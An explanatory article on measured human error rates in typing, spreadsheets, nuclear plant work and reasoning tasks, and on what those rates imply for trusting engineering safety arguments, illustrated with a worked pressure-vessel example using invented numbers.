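# Human error rates and the reliability of scientific and engineering claims

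## Types of error and how error rates are measured

Human error rates measure how often people make mistakes when they act, calculate or reason, and how many errors they miss when they check. Researchers have collected these rates for about a century, in fields including typing, algebra, programming, nursing, flying and nuclear plant operation. The rates help make that work safer. They also affect how much people should trust written reasoning, such as a mathematical proof, a scientific result or an engineer's argument that a structure will hold.

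In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report whose writers estimate the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader who simply adopts that number assumes that the writers made no serious mistake. But writers are fallible, and among a billion arguments that look equally sound, many would surely have hidden flaws. The chance of a flaw in the argument may therefore be much larger than one in a billion, and the reader needs some idea of how large.

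### Counting errors

In an example with invented numbers, an engineer uses a 100-step calculation to conclude that a pressure vessel has a one in ten million chance of failing in a year. Each step is an error opportunity, meaning one action, statement or step that the engineer could get wrong. The base error rate is the share of such steps that engineers get wrong over the long run, under ordinary conditions. If that rate is one in a hundred, the calculation initially contains one error on average.

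A colleague then checks the work. If the colleague finds 60% of the errors, the detection rate is 60%. If the corrections introduce no new errors, the average number of errors falls from 1 to 0.4. Errors that remain after all checking are called residual errors.

A single detection rate hides a good deal, because people notice some kinds of error far more readily than others.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

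Psychologists usually sort errors by what the person meant to do. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as the performance of an action other than the one intended. He worked from roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and excluded errors in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. In one of his examples, a driver plans a suitable route to the fish store, but the route is almost the same as the way home, and the stronger habit of driving home makes the driver miss the turn.

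The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), covers the ground that Norman left out. A lapse is a failure of memory, typically a forgotten step. A mistake is a wrong plan, however well the person carries it out. Some mistakes are rule-based, where the person misapplies a familiar rule or follows a bad one, and others are knowledge-based, where the person has no rule to go on. Reason's hospital examples make the differences plain:

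- A physician writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 (a slip).
- A nurse gives a dose late (a lapse).
- A physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble (a rule-based mistake).
- A junior doctor does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment at all (a knowledge-based mistake).

The engineer with the pressure vessel could make the same types of error by copying 12 millimetres as 21, forgetting a load, using a thin-wall formula on a thick wall, or not knowing that hydrogen can make steel brittle.

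Slips are easier to notice than mistakes because what happens differs from what the person meant to do. Norman observed that people catch many slips as they make them, and inferred that some mental process monitors behaviour separately from the process that produces it. Mistakes are harder to notice because the action matches the plan. Reason, as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and that people may dispute them even after someone points them out.

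Experiments mostly support the theory that people detect slips more often than mistakes, though the size of the difference varies. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews several of them. In a 1984 study by Carl Martin Allwood, 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistical problems. They caught 87% of their errors of execution, which resemble slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. Antonio Rizzo and colleagues (1987) recorded 1,277 errors by people using a database. In one version of the task, people missed 16% of their slips and lapses and 18% of their knowledge-based mistakes. In the other version, they missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of their knowledge-based mistakes.

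In spreadsheet research, detection rates vary widely by type of error. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough rates of 85% to 99% for slips and lapses, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for errors in the overall model, such as a factor the builder left out.

Alexander's own data seem to conflict with this, but they are weak evidence of how easily people catch slips in general. She classified the errors in 245 aviation incident reports and found no significant difference in who caught slips, lapses and mistakes; air traffic controllers caught more than half of each. However, pilots report errors that got far enough to matter. A slip that a pilot corrects within seconds never reaches the database, and slips made up only a fifth of her sample.

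In an experiment reported in *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), solvers caught 25 of their 56 errors, most commonly because a computed value looked extreme. That cue can be missing in calculations of very small risks. An engineer who computes a failure probability of 3 will know at once that something is wrong, but may not notice an answer of one in ten million where the right one is one in ten thousand, because both look reasonable.

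### Errors, flawed arguments and false conclusions

An argument can hold despite an error in the document, and its conclusion can be true even if the argument fails.

Panko's paper contains a good example of an error that doesn't affect the argument. The text gives the chance that a spreadsheet with N formulas has at least one error as roughly C^N, where C is the error rate per formula. For a 5% error rate and ten formulas, that comes to less than one in a trillion. The argument relies instead on the paper's table, which has the correct value, 40.1%.

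An error is material if it removes the support for the conclusion, so whether it is material depends on what the writer concludes. Suppose an engineer calculates that a vessel's chance of failure is one in ten million, but has dropped a factor of three, and the correct figure is three in ten million. The error is material if the engineer claims that the chance is "one in ten million", but not if the claim is "less than one in a million".

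A conclusion can be true even if the argument for it contains a material error. A vessel may be strong enough although the calculation is worthless, perhaps because the manufacturer used thicker steel than specified. Ord and colleagues treat the risk as unknown, rather than high, when an argument is unsound. A count of errors therefore overstates the number of flawed arguments, which in turn overstates the number of false conclusions. Conversely, years without a failure do not vindicate a safety argument (reasoning offered to show that a system is acceptably safe) if failure was fairly unlikely anyway.

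### The chance of at least one error

Suppose each step in a piece of work goes wrong with probability p. The chance that one step is right is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one does not change the chance of an error in another, the chance that all n steps are right is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 100 steps and a base error rate of 1%, the engineer's chance of making at least one error is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The colleague's check lowers the error rate to 0.4% per step, which reduces the chance of at least one residual error to about 33%. If one residual error in four is material (another invented figure), the material error rate is 0.1% per step and the chance of at least one material error is about 9.5%, nearly a million times the failure probability the engineer calculated.

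People tend to underestimate how errors accumulate. Panko reports that many people, told that 5% of formulas are wrong, guess that a spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance of containing an error. With 100 formulas, the chance is 99.4%.

Independence is often a poor assumption. Reason describes "recurrent error traps", situations that keep producing the same error in different people. The general rule for two events uses conditional probability, the chance of one event given another, written P(B | A):

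P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Suppose two checkers each miss 40% of errors. If they miss them independently, both miss a given error with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the second checker misses 80% of the errors that the first one missed, that probability is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%. This tendency of one failure to make another more likely is called dependence. It makes two checks less effective, but among the steps of a calculation it can make an error-free result more likely. When a tired engineer makes errors in clusters, the same average number of errors falls on fewer calculations, so the formula for independent steps overstates the chance that a calculation contains at least one error.

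The expert's figure of one in a billion is a conditional probability. Ord and colleagues write it as P(X | A), the chance of the catastrophe X given that the argument A is sound. The argument-failure probability, P(not A), is the chance that a safety argument contains a material error. An overall estimate of the risk needs both of these and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

### How researchers measure error rates

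Measured error rates can depend enormously on how errors are counted. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Kenneth Barker in which an observer watched nine nurses and recorded 93 medication errors, none of which the nurses had noticed. Scaled up to a year, the observations implied about 51,000 errors, while staff had filed 36 incident reports. The later *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, which covers 28 studies, likewise found that direct observation detected the most drug-related problems and incident reports the fewest.

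Observation is the most direct way to measure a base error rate, and it works best where the right answer is known beforehand, as with a doctor's order or an arithmetic problem. Researchers have to decide whether to count errors that people correct as they go. The measured rates can be too low or too high. Alexander notes that laboratory tasks are mostly simple and self-paced, with few competing demands, which makes the rates too low for a busy workplace. People who know they are being watched may also take more care, which lowers the rate further. Using students in place of experienced staff raises it.

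To measure a detection rate, researchers plant errors and count how many a checker finds. They can also use the results to estimate the number of natural errors. Suppose a checker finds 12 of 20 planted errors, a rate of 60%, and 6 natural ones. If natural errors are equally easy to find, there were about 10, and 4 remain. But natural errors are often harder to find. A researcher can easily plant a wrong digit but will struggle to plant a misunderstanding of the whole problem. Checkers in an experiment also usually know that there are errors to look for. Both facts inflate the detection rate, so the estimate of the remaining errors is too low.

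Audits of finished work avoid the artificial setting of an experiment. Auditors miss errors too, so their counts are normally a minimum, unless they chose the work because it looked suspicious. Audits also lose information about causes. Panko points out that the division of errors into slips, lapses and mistakes suits observation of people at work, and that we should not assume it works reliably on a finished spreadsheet.

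Other measures include only errors that somebody notices and then records or reports. Abigail Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* draws on a diary study of nearly 600 slips and mistakes, which provides rich information about how people discover their errors but omits the errors they never discover. Voluntary reports miss even more errors, which the US National Academies' *Preventing Medication Errors* attributes to time pressure, fear of punishment and the lack of any perceived benefit from reporting.

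Corrections and retractions of scientific papers also undercount errors. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because a journal retracts a paper only when the flaw is both substantial and obvious to other researchers. They cite a statistical model in which the retraction rate would be at least sixteen times higher if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions for misconduct inflate the count of honest errors, but probably by much less than undetected flaws reduce it.

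Repeating a study can expose errors that nobody would find by reading it. But counting failed repeats is likely to overstate error in the original work, since a repeat can also fail by chance, because conditions differed, or because the second team made a mistake. If both teams use the same faulty instrument or assumption, their results will agree and the repeat will not reveal the error.

Panko advises measuring the same thing in several ways and trusting a result more when the methods agree. That seems right, provided the methods do not miss the same errors. There is no consensus on the best method even in medicine, where the comparisons are most extensive. Manias (2013), in *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice*, compared seven methods and found too little evidence to prefer any of them for routine use.

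### The objection to "human error"

Many safety scientists distrust the idea of human error. Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) set out the case in *State of science*. People use the term for three different things: the cause of an accident, the act itself and the harm that followed. They also tend to apply it in hindsight. Alexander quotes a definition from David Woods and colleagues in which an error is performance that is clearly substandard "when viewed in retrospect". Investigators who know the outcome find the warning signs obvious, and people assign more blame when the harm is worse. Investigators often stop looking for causes once they have named the person nearest the accident.

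In a classic example from the Second World War, B-17 bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis saw that the two switches were identical and sat side by side, so he attached a small rubber wheel to one and a wedge to the other. According to Read and colleagues, this and related work on cockpit design made such "pilot errors" virtually disappear.

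Read and colleagues extend the criticism to human error probabilities, which industrial risk analysts use to estimate the chance that a person fails at a specified task. They cite doubts about these estimates and about the reliability of the methods that produce them. They would stop using human error to explain accidents and study the whole system instead, though they accept that the concept has some value in psychology and design.

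The objection that errors are identified only in hindsight is very strong against figures drawn from accident inquiries, such as the common claim that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes, because these figures depend heavily on where investigators stopped looking for causes. The objection is much weaker when the standard of correctness exists before the work begins. For example, any answer other than 56 for seven times eight is wrong whether or not the vessel bursts, and an observer with an answer key can count such errors without hindsight. The B-17 case also supports counting errors, since the evidence that the new controls worked is that the number of errors fell.

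The critics do establish that a measured error rate depends on the person, the task and the conditions together. Reason cites British railway studies which found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger. This suggests that the problem was badly placed signals more than careless drivers. An average rate per driver would have been too high for most signals and far too low for the worst ones. Similarly, an error rate from students doing short sums is some guide to the error rate in an engineer's 100-step calculation, but differences in skill, time pressure and tools are reasons to use a wide range instead of a single figure.

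## Estimating how many errors a piece of work starts with

To estimate how many errors a calculation contains before anyone else checks it, an analyst counts the steps, picks an error rate for each type of step and multiplies the two. Picking the rate is the hard part, because published rates range from about one error in 10,000 tries to more than one in three, depending on the task and conditions.

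### Rates for writing, programming and spreadsheets

People make errors much less often when copying something than when thinking something out. Panko's *Thinking is Bad* compiles error rates of roughly 0.2% to 0.5% for mechanical actions, such as typing a word or pointing to a spreadsheet cell, and about 2% to 5% for small pieces of thinking, such as writing a sentence, a formula or a line of code.

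Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives some of the data behind the higher range. Software companies often have several people check a program line by line for errors, which is called code inspection. In four sets of industrial records covering about 10,000 inspections, inspectors found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines. The lowest rate comes from a set of more than 6,000 inspections, and the highest from AT&T's records on 2.5 million lines of code. In 14 laboratory experiments, 967 people who built spreadsheets alone made errors in 3.9% of cells.

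These figures agree fairly well, considering how different the work was. The code figures, like most audit counts, are minimums. Programmers could also correct their own work before an inspection, so the rates describe finished code rather than first attempts. An analyst who starts from such a rate should not subtract the author's own corrections again.

A count of steps can also miss errors of omission, because it doesn't include steps the author left out. In one spreadsheet experiment by Panko and a colleague, 31% of the errors were omissions. In another, with a different task, 53% were. The instructions for that task gave the size of a building crew, the number of days and the hours per day in just two short sentences, and participants often forgot one of the three. So the number and type of errors can depend heavily on the wording of the problem.

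### Human error probabilities in industry

Engineers who estimate the risk of an industrial accident need error rates for much more specific tasks, such as reading a meter or reopening a valve. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) provides tables of these rates. Swain and Guttmann, who worked at Sandia Laboratories, wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Their method is called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

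An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small tasks, looks up a human error probability for each one, and adjusts it for the working conditions. The analyst then allows for dependence between tasks and for the chance that somebody catches the error. Each probability has a range around it, which covers differences between people and plants as well as the writers' own uncertainty. Some examples:

| Error | Estimated probability | Range |
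|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a single spoken instruction | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.5% |
| Forgetting any of five spoken instructions | 10% | 5% to 50% |
| Doing a step in a written procedure wrongly | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Skipping an item in a long written list | 1% | 0.5% to 5% |
| Skipping an item in a long list with check boxes, used correctly | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% |
| Making an error in simple arithmetic | 1% | 0.5% to 5% |
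| Failing to restore an untagged valve after maintenance | 5% | 1% to 10% |

The adjustments for stress and experience are multipliers. Very low stress doubles the probability of error in step-by-step work. Moderately high stress doubles it for experienced staff following a procedure, and multiplies it by five if they have to diagnose a problem and decide what to do. Under moderately high stress, novices (people with less than six months in the job) have twice the error rate of experienced staff, so an error probability of 1% would become 10% for a novice diagnosing a fault. For extreme stress, Swain and Guttmann replace the multipliers with a 25% chance of error for everyone.

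The figure for arithmetic rests on better evidence than many of the others. Twelve experienced inspectors measured the positions of nine holes in a steel plate and calculated each position as six-digit numbers. They made 9 errors in 698 opportunities, or 1.3%. With so few errors, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.4%. In earlier experiments, university students made errors in about 0.2% of digits when adding, subtracting or dividing, which is equivalent to about 1.2% of six-digit answers. Naval cadets made errors in 0.7% of digits when adding and 1.6% when subtracting.

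Much of the rest is expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann describe the multipliers as "based on our judgment", and say they have no objective data behind their estimates of how often staff ignore written procedures. They found hardly any recorded error probabilities from nuclear plants. US plants reported incidents to the regulator, but those reports leave out errors that somebody corrected in time and usually don't include how often staff did the same task correctly. Similarly, converting Barker's count of 93 hospital medication errors into a rate per dose requires the number of doses the nurses gave.

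Because data were scarce, analysts of weapon systems for many years assigned an error probability of 1% to almost every human action. Swain and Guttmann thought this was often too pessimistic. They also pointed out that 1% is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes errors that people correct at once. A driver who starts a car three times a day and puts the key in upside down 1% of the time will do so about once a month, and will always notice.

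### The NRC's newer data

The NRC has since put together a much larger collection. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, combine records from nuclear plants and simulators with results from aviation, other industries and laboratory experiments. The NRC released the final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), in January and added *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July.

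The rates in the next table are from the earlier draft by Xing and colleagues, who cautioned that nobody had yet independently verified the individual figures. The first four rates come from maintenance work at German nuclear plants.

| Task | Observed error rate |
|---|---|
| Operating a circuit breaker under normal conditions | 1 in 490 (0.2%) |
| Reassembling parts of a component | 1 in 36 (2.8%) |
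| Connecting a cable from test equipment to a control cabinet | 1 in 33 (3%) |
| Transporting fuel assemblies | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Measuring voltage or resistance with a digital meter (experienced technicians, morning) | 4.5% |
| The same measurements with an analogue meter | 11% |
| Solving simple geometric analogies, no time pressure | 1.2% |
| Solving complex geometric analogies under time pressure | 37.5% |

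Xing and colleagues also looked for the lowest error rates that people achieve when conditions are good. These are about 0.01% to 0.1% for noticing information and for carrying out actions, about 0.1% to 1% for diagnosing a problem, and about 1% for making decisions. The figure for decisions comes mainly from SACADA, a system that collects data on how nuclear plant operators perform in simulator training (Chang and Franklin, 2018, *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*).

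These low figures should be interpreted with care because operators in simulators generally work in crews and check each other, so the rates already include the effect of some checking. The databases also use different units. SACADA records errors per training objective, which can take several steps, while a similar Korean database records them per procedure step. A rate of 1% per objective could mean a much lower rate per step.

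The NRC's method for using the data, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) set out in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, differs from most older methods in how it combines bad conditions. The analyst starts with a base probability that reflects how familiar and complex the task is and how good the information is. Each further problem, such as noise or fatigue, has a weight w, which is the error rate with the problem divided by the error rate without it. Leaving aside possible interactions and later recovery from the error, the probability is

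P = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …].

Suppose the base probability is 1%, and two problems have weights of 2 and 5. The formula gives 1% × (1 + 1 + 4), or 6%. Most older methods would multiply the weights and get 10%. The evidence seems to favour adding. In an analysis of 31 papers that Xing and colleagues cite, multiplying tended to overestimate the combined effect, while adding came close to it. But the combined effect can be worse than the sum, particularly when two tasks compete for the same limited memory.

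### Predictions compared with observed failures

Barry Kirwan and colleagues published a validation exercise on THERP and two other techniques in 1996 and 1997. In 2015, Shirley, Smidts and colleagues were still assessing what a full-scale validation would involve, in *Validating THERP*. Xing and colleagues say that many of the older methods lack a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

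Rates that other researchers observed later provide a rough check on some of THERP's estimates. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of picking the wrong control from a group of identical ones, told apart only by their labels, at 0.3%. In the German plants, staff selected a wrong control of similar design seven times. The draft of IDHEAS-DATA gives the number of opportunities as 3,588 in one place and 8,058 in another, so the observed rate was either 0.2% or 0.09%. Swain and Guttmann estimated a 1% chance of failing to join a connector properly. The German error rate for connecting a test cable was 3%, but if that was a single error in 33 attempts, the true rate could be between about 0.1% and 16%.

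The match is much worse in a simulator study of control-room displays. Swain and Guttmann estimated a 0.1% chance of misreading a digital display, so even ten readings would carry only a 1% chance of error. When nuclear plant operators checked several values on a conventional numerical display, they got 20% of the answers wrong. A newer display that showed trends and ranges as graphics reduced this to 11%. The tasks were very short and may have been harder or more hurried than ordinary work, but that would have to explain a very large difference.

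Swain and Guttmann had too little data on errors of judgement and declined to give a rate, so there was no prediction to test. The simulator figure of about 1% for decisions came decades later.

The comparisons are few, and the tasks do not match exactly. They suggest that THERP's estimates may be accurate to within a factor of three or four for simple manual tasks, but could be wrong by a factor of ten or more when a person has to take in several things at once.

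### How small rates add up

When errors are rare and independent, the chance of at least one depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors, which is the number of steps n times the error rate p. The exact chance, 1 − (1 − p)^n, is then very close to 1 − e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. So 1,000 steps at 0.1% carry about the same risk of an error as the engineer's 100 steps at 1%.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
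|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Panko collected the results of audits of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Each audit took several days. Most of the auditors were commercial firms, and one group worked for a tax authority in the United Kingdom. They found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets, and the share in individual sets ranged from 86% to 100%.

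This confirms that most sizeable spreadsheets contain errors, but it is weak evidence for any particular error rate. If every spreadsheet had 100 separate formulas, an error rate of 2.8% per formula would put errors in 94% of them. With 1,000 separate formulas, 0.28% would be enough. One census of 65,806 spreadsheets in two organisations found an average of more than 4,000 formulas each, although many of those would have been copies. The 94% figure also does not separate material errors from harmless ones.

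Error rates per cell are more informative, but Panko has them for only three of the 85 spreadsheets. They were 1.2%, 2.2% and 2.5%, within the range he expected and somewhat below the laboratory average of 3.9%.

The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same as the work gets longer, but it sometimes rises. Airline pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers to show that they understood. In a study that Xing and colleagues cite, pilots made errors in repeating 3.6% of transmissions that contained five pieces of information. If each piece carried the same independent risk, the rate for 17 pieces would be about 12%. The observed rate was 32%, and beyond 20 pieces it was more than 50%. The pilots had to remember everything until the controller finished speaking, so each extra item made the others harder to remember. This is less of a problem for an engineer working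 on paper, but it might be as serious if a calculation requires keeping many conditions in mind at once.

### Experience, care and laboratory tasks

Experience reduces errors, but by less than many people would expect. Panko cites five studies in which inexperienced people made about twice as many errors as experienced ones. He also uses THERP's multipliers to argue that error rates hardly fall after the first six months, though those multipliers are themselves a matter of judgement. In a driving experiment in the NRC's collection, experienced drivers had an error rate of 12% on easy tasks, compared with 21% for less experienced drivers. On complex tasks the rates were 25% and 32%, a smaller relative difference. Among the pilots who repeated instructions, flying experience had no correlation with errors.

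It seems reasonable to halve an error rate that came from beginners when estimating the rate for experienced people in the ordinary steps of a calculation, but there is no good reason to divide it by ten. Halving is a poor guide to errors in choosing the right method, where experience may well make more difference than it does in carrying the method out.

Careful people still make errors. The inspectors who measured the steel plate were experienced, and their work emphasised accuracy, but they made errors in 1.3% of their calculations. In the experiment with geometric analogies, removing time pressure cut the error rate from 4.6% to 1.2% on simple problems and from 37.5% to 8.3% on complex ones. Swain and Guttmann estimate that check boxes reduce skipped steps by a factor of about three if people use them properly, but that people misuse them about half the time. Panko thinks that removing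 stress and haste lowers error rates only to a minimum level, and that people overestimate the benefits of care because they notice few of their own errors and remember the ones they fixed.

A more serious objection is that laboratory tasks are unlike real work, and Swain and Guttmann largely accept it. They note that experimenters often make tasks artificially difficult and count very small deviations as errors. For certain maintenance jobs, two earlier researchers multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008, a 125-fold reduction. If a correction of that size applied to engineering calculations, most of the concern about errors in them would disappear.

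The correction probably does not apply, because much of it seems to be about how large a deviation must be to count as an error. In one study, British naval petty officers read dials aloud and were wrong by more than one digit in 60 of 2,520 readings, or 2.4%. Swain and Guttmann reasoned from a related experiment that allowing one more digit would cut the rate about tenfold. Operators in a plant rarely need a reading to the nearest digit, so the lower rate is appropriate for them. In a calculation, the equivalent question is whether an error is material. If an analyst plans to estimate the share of material errors separately, also reducing the starting rate for this reason would count the same correction twice.

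The laboratory rate of 3.9% per spreadsheet cell is only about one to three times the rates from industrial code and from the three audited spreadsheets. Error rates in research and original engineering may differ from all of these. A researcher who works on a problem for months has many chances to notice that a result makes no sense, but new work often has no procedure to follow and no known answer to compare with. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

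### A rate for the pressure vessel calculation

Sorting the 100 steps of the engineer's calculation by type makes it easier to choose an error rate. Suppose the engineer copies a number from a table or an earlier page in 40 steps, does arithmetic in 40, and chooses or sets up a formula in 20.

Swain and Guttmann report that skilled machinists made errors in 0.4% of cases when copying six-digit numbers, so a rate of 0.4% is a reasonable choice for the copying. Their figure of 1% will do for the arithmetic. For the formulas, 3% is near the middle of Panko's range. The expected number of errors is then

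40 × 0.4% + 40 × 1% + 20 × 3% = 0.16 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.16.

The 20 steps that involve formulas account for more than half of the expected errors, although they are only a fifth of the work. If software did the copying and arithmetic without error, the expected number of errors would fall only to 0.6, and the chance of at least one error would still be about 46%.

For simplicity, the example keeps the single rate of 1% per step, which gives a 63% chance of at least one error. The evidence would also support other rates. At 0.3% per step, which might suit an experienced engineer doing routine work with plenty of time, the chance is 26%. At 3%, which is closer to the rates for code and spreadsheets, it is 95%.

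## Allowing for faulty reasoning and overconfidence

An engineer can copy every number and do all the arithmetic correctly but still draw a conclusion that does not follow. Errors of inference are harder to deal with than slips because many people make the same ones, so a colleague who checks the work may make them too. The wrong answer also tends to feel right, so people see little reason to check it again.

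### Errors in short deductions

A deduction is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. One of the simplest forms is modus ponens: if I have measles, I have a fever; I have measles; so I have a fever. Almost everyone gets this right. Modus tollens works backwards from a missing consequence. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) gives this example: if I have measles, I have a fever; I don't have a fever; so I don't have measles. This is also valid, but people find it harder.

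The psychologist Peter Wason devised a well-known test of the same idea. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 2 and 7. The person taking the test is asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The right answer is to turn over the A and the 7, because an odd number on the back of the A or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. The K is irrelevant, since the rule only concerns vowels. Nothing on the back of the 2 could break the rule, which allows a consonant with an even number, but many people want to turn it over.

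Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that only 4% of people chose those two cards. Another 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined hundreds of later experiments and confirmed that people tend to overlook a card that could prove the rule false.

An engineer could make the same error when testing the rule that vessels which pass a certain inspection do not burst. Checking whether the intact vessels had passed is like turning over the 2. The engineer should check whether any of the vessels that burst had passed, because a single one would refute the rule.

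Syllogisms are arguments with two premises about "all", "some" or "none" of a group. *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reviews a century of experiments on them. Students at a highly selective American university drew valid conclusions on 55% of the problems, and students at a non-selective Italian university did so on 37%. Each sample had only 20 people, and individual scores ranged from 15% to 85%.

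The form of a problem makes an enormous difference. Children can solve some syllogisms, while hardly any adults can solve others. One of the hard ones starts from these premises:

- No artists are bakers.
- Some bakers are chemists.

The premises imply that some chemists are not artists, namely the ones who are bakers. It is tempting to conclude instead that some artists are not chemists, but every artist could be a chemist without contradicting either premise. The premises introduce artists first, and people prefer conclusions that do the same. In one of the studies that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird review, people found the valid conclusion around 80% of the time when it followed their preferred order and around 20% when it didn't.

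People can make mistakes even when reasoning from a single premise. In one experiment, about a third of the participants accepted that if all A are B, then all B are A. An engineer who reasons this way would see that all the vessels that failed had cracks and conclude that all vessels with cracks fail.

People are also more likely to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and this bias is stronger when the argument is invalid. For example, many people accept the argument that all roses are flowers because all flowers have petals and all roses have petals. The same reasoning would prove that all cats are dogs, because all dogs breathe and all cats breathe. This bias is a particular problem for safety arguments, since the people who write and check them often expect the system to be safe.

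These figures are not suitable as error rates for the steps of a calculation. Psychologists choose such problems partly because people get them wrong, and most steps in a technical argument are closer to modus ponens. The finding that the errors are systematic is more useful. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird found that results from different studies were highly correlated, so if one group of people gets a problem wrong, another group probably will too.

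### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? According to Panko, who takes the problem from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, about half of people immediately answer ten cents.

If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, and

x + (x + 1) = 1.10, so x = 0.05.

The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. This check takes a few seconds, but people who answer ten cents usually don't feel a need for it. Kahneman argues that the mind replaces the problem with an easier one, $1.10 minus a dollar, without the person noticing.

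When errors are random, two people will rarely get the same wrong answer to a sum, so agreement is good evidence that they are right. But if half of people wrongly answer ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem, two people working separately will agree on that answer about a quarter of the time.

### Familiar content, training and discussion

The abstract of *A cheater-detection module?* notes that most people fail the card problem when the rule describes how things are, but solve it when the rule states what someone must do. For example, people readily see that enforcing a minimum drinking age means checking what young people are drinking as well as the ages of people drinking alcohol. But familiar content does not always help, because it also leads people to accept the argument about roses.

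Feedback can quickly improve reasoning. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reproduces the abstract of a meta-analysis of 228 experiments. In a version of the task with repeated choices, people who learned the result of each choice switched from looking for examples of the rule to looking for potential counterexamples.

Evidence on other kinds of help is mixed. In one study that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird describe, people made fewer errors after matching statements to diagrams of overlapping circles. In another, people solved the same syllogisms with and without cut-out shapes that represented the individuals. The shapes led them to consider more possibilities but did not change their accuracy.

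Groups were much less likely than individuals to make errors in an experiment reported in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003). Students built a two-year income forecast from a written description. Of the 35 who worked alone, 86% made at least one error, compared with 27% of the 15 groups of three.

If each group had simply adopted the work of its best member, about 0.86³, or 64%, of groups would still have made an error, because all three members would have erred alone. The groups did better than this, so their members seem to have corrected different parts of one another's work. However, fifteen groups is a small sample, and many of the errors in such a task are slips or omissions. Discussion may be less likely to correct an error that all three people find convincing.

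### How often people are wrong when they feel sure

A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 90% of the statements they are 90% sure of are true. The students in Panko's experiment were far too confident. Those who worked alone put the chance that they had made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. Groups estimated 13%, and the actual figure was 27%. Their estimates were closer mainly because a smaller share of them made errors.

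Panko later showed one class these results and asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought their spreadsheet was correct. Well over half did. If that class was typical, most of those who raised their hands had made an error.

*Knowing with Certainty* (1977), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, examines how often people are wrong when they are extremely confident. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and gave the odds that each answer was right. If their odds were accurate, fewer than one in 100 of the answers they gave odds of 100 to 1 or more would be wrong. In one of the experiments, about one in eight was wrong. Participants were also willing to bet money on their odds.

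These results probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary technical work, because general-knowledge questions seem to produce relatively high overconfidence (Plous, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, 1993). As questions get harder, accuracy falls a lot but confidence falls only slightly, and on very easy questions people are often less confident than they should be. Overconfidence is therefore likely to be worst in the difficult parts of an argument.

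Experience alone does not prevent errors or overconfidence. In a 1987 study by Polly Brown and John Gould, nine highly experienced spreadsheet developers built three spreadsheets each. All nine made at least one error, and 63% of the spreadsheets were wrong, but on average the developers described themselves as "quite confident".

Some experts are well calibrated, including weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players. But blackjack dealers are no better calibrated about blackjack than other people, even though they see thousands of hands. The psychologist James Shanteau concluded that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent, detailed feedback about their errors. A forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player analyses each hand, but a dealer has no need to think about a hand once it is over.

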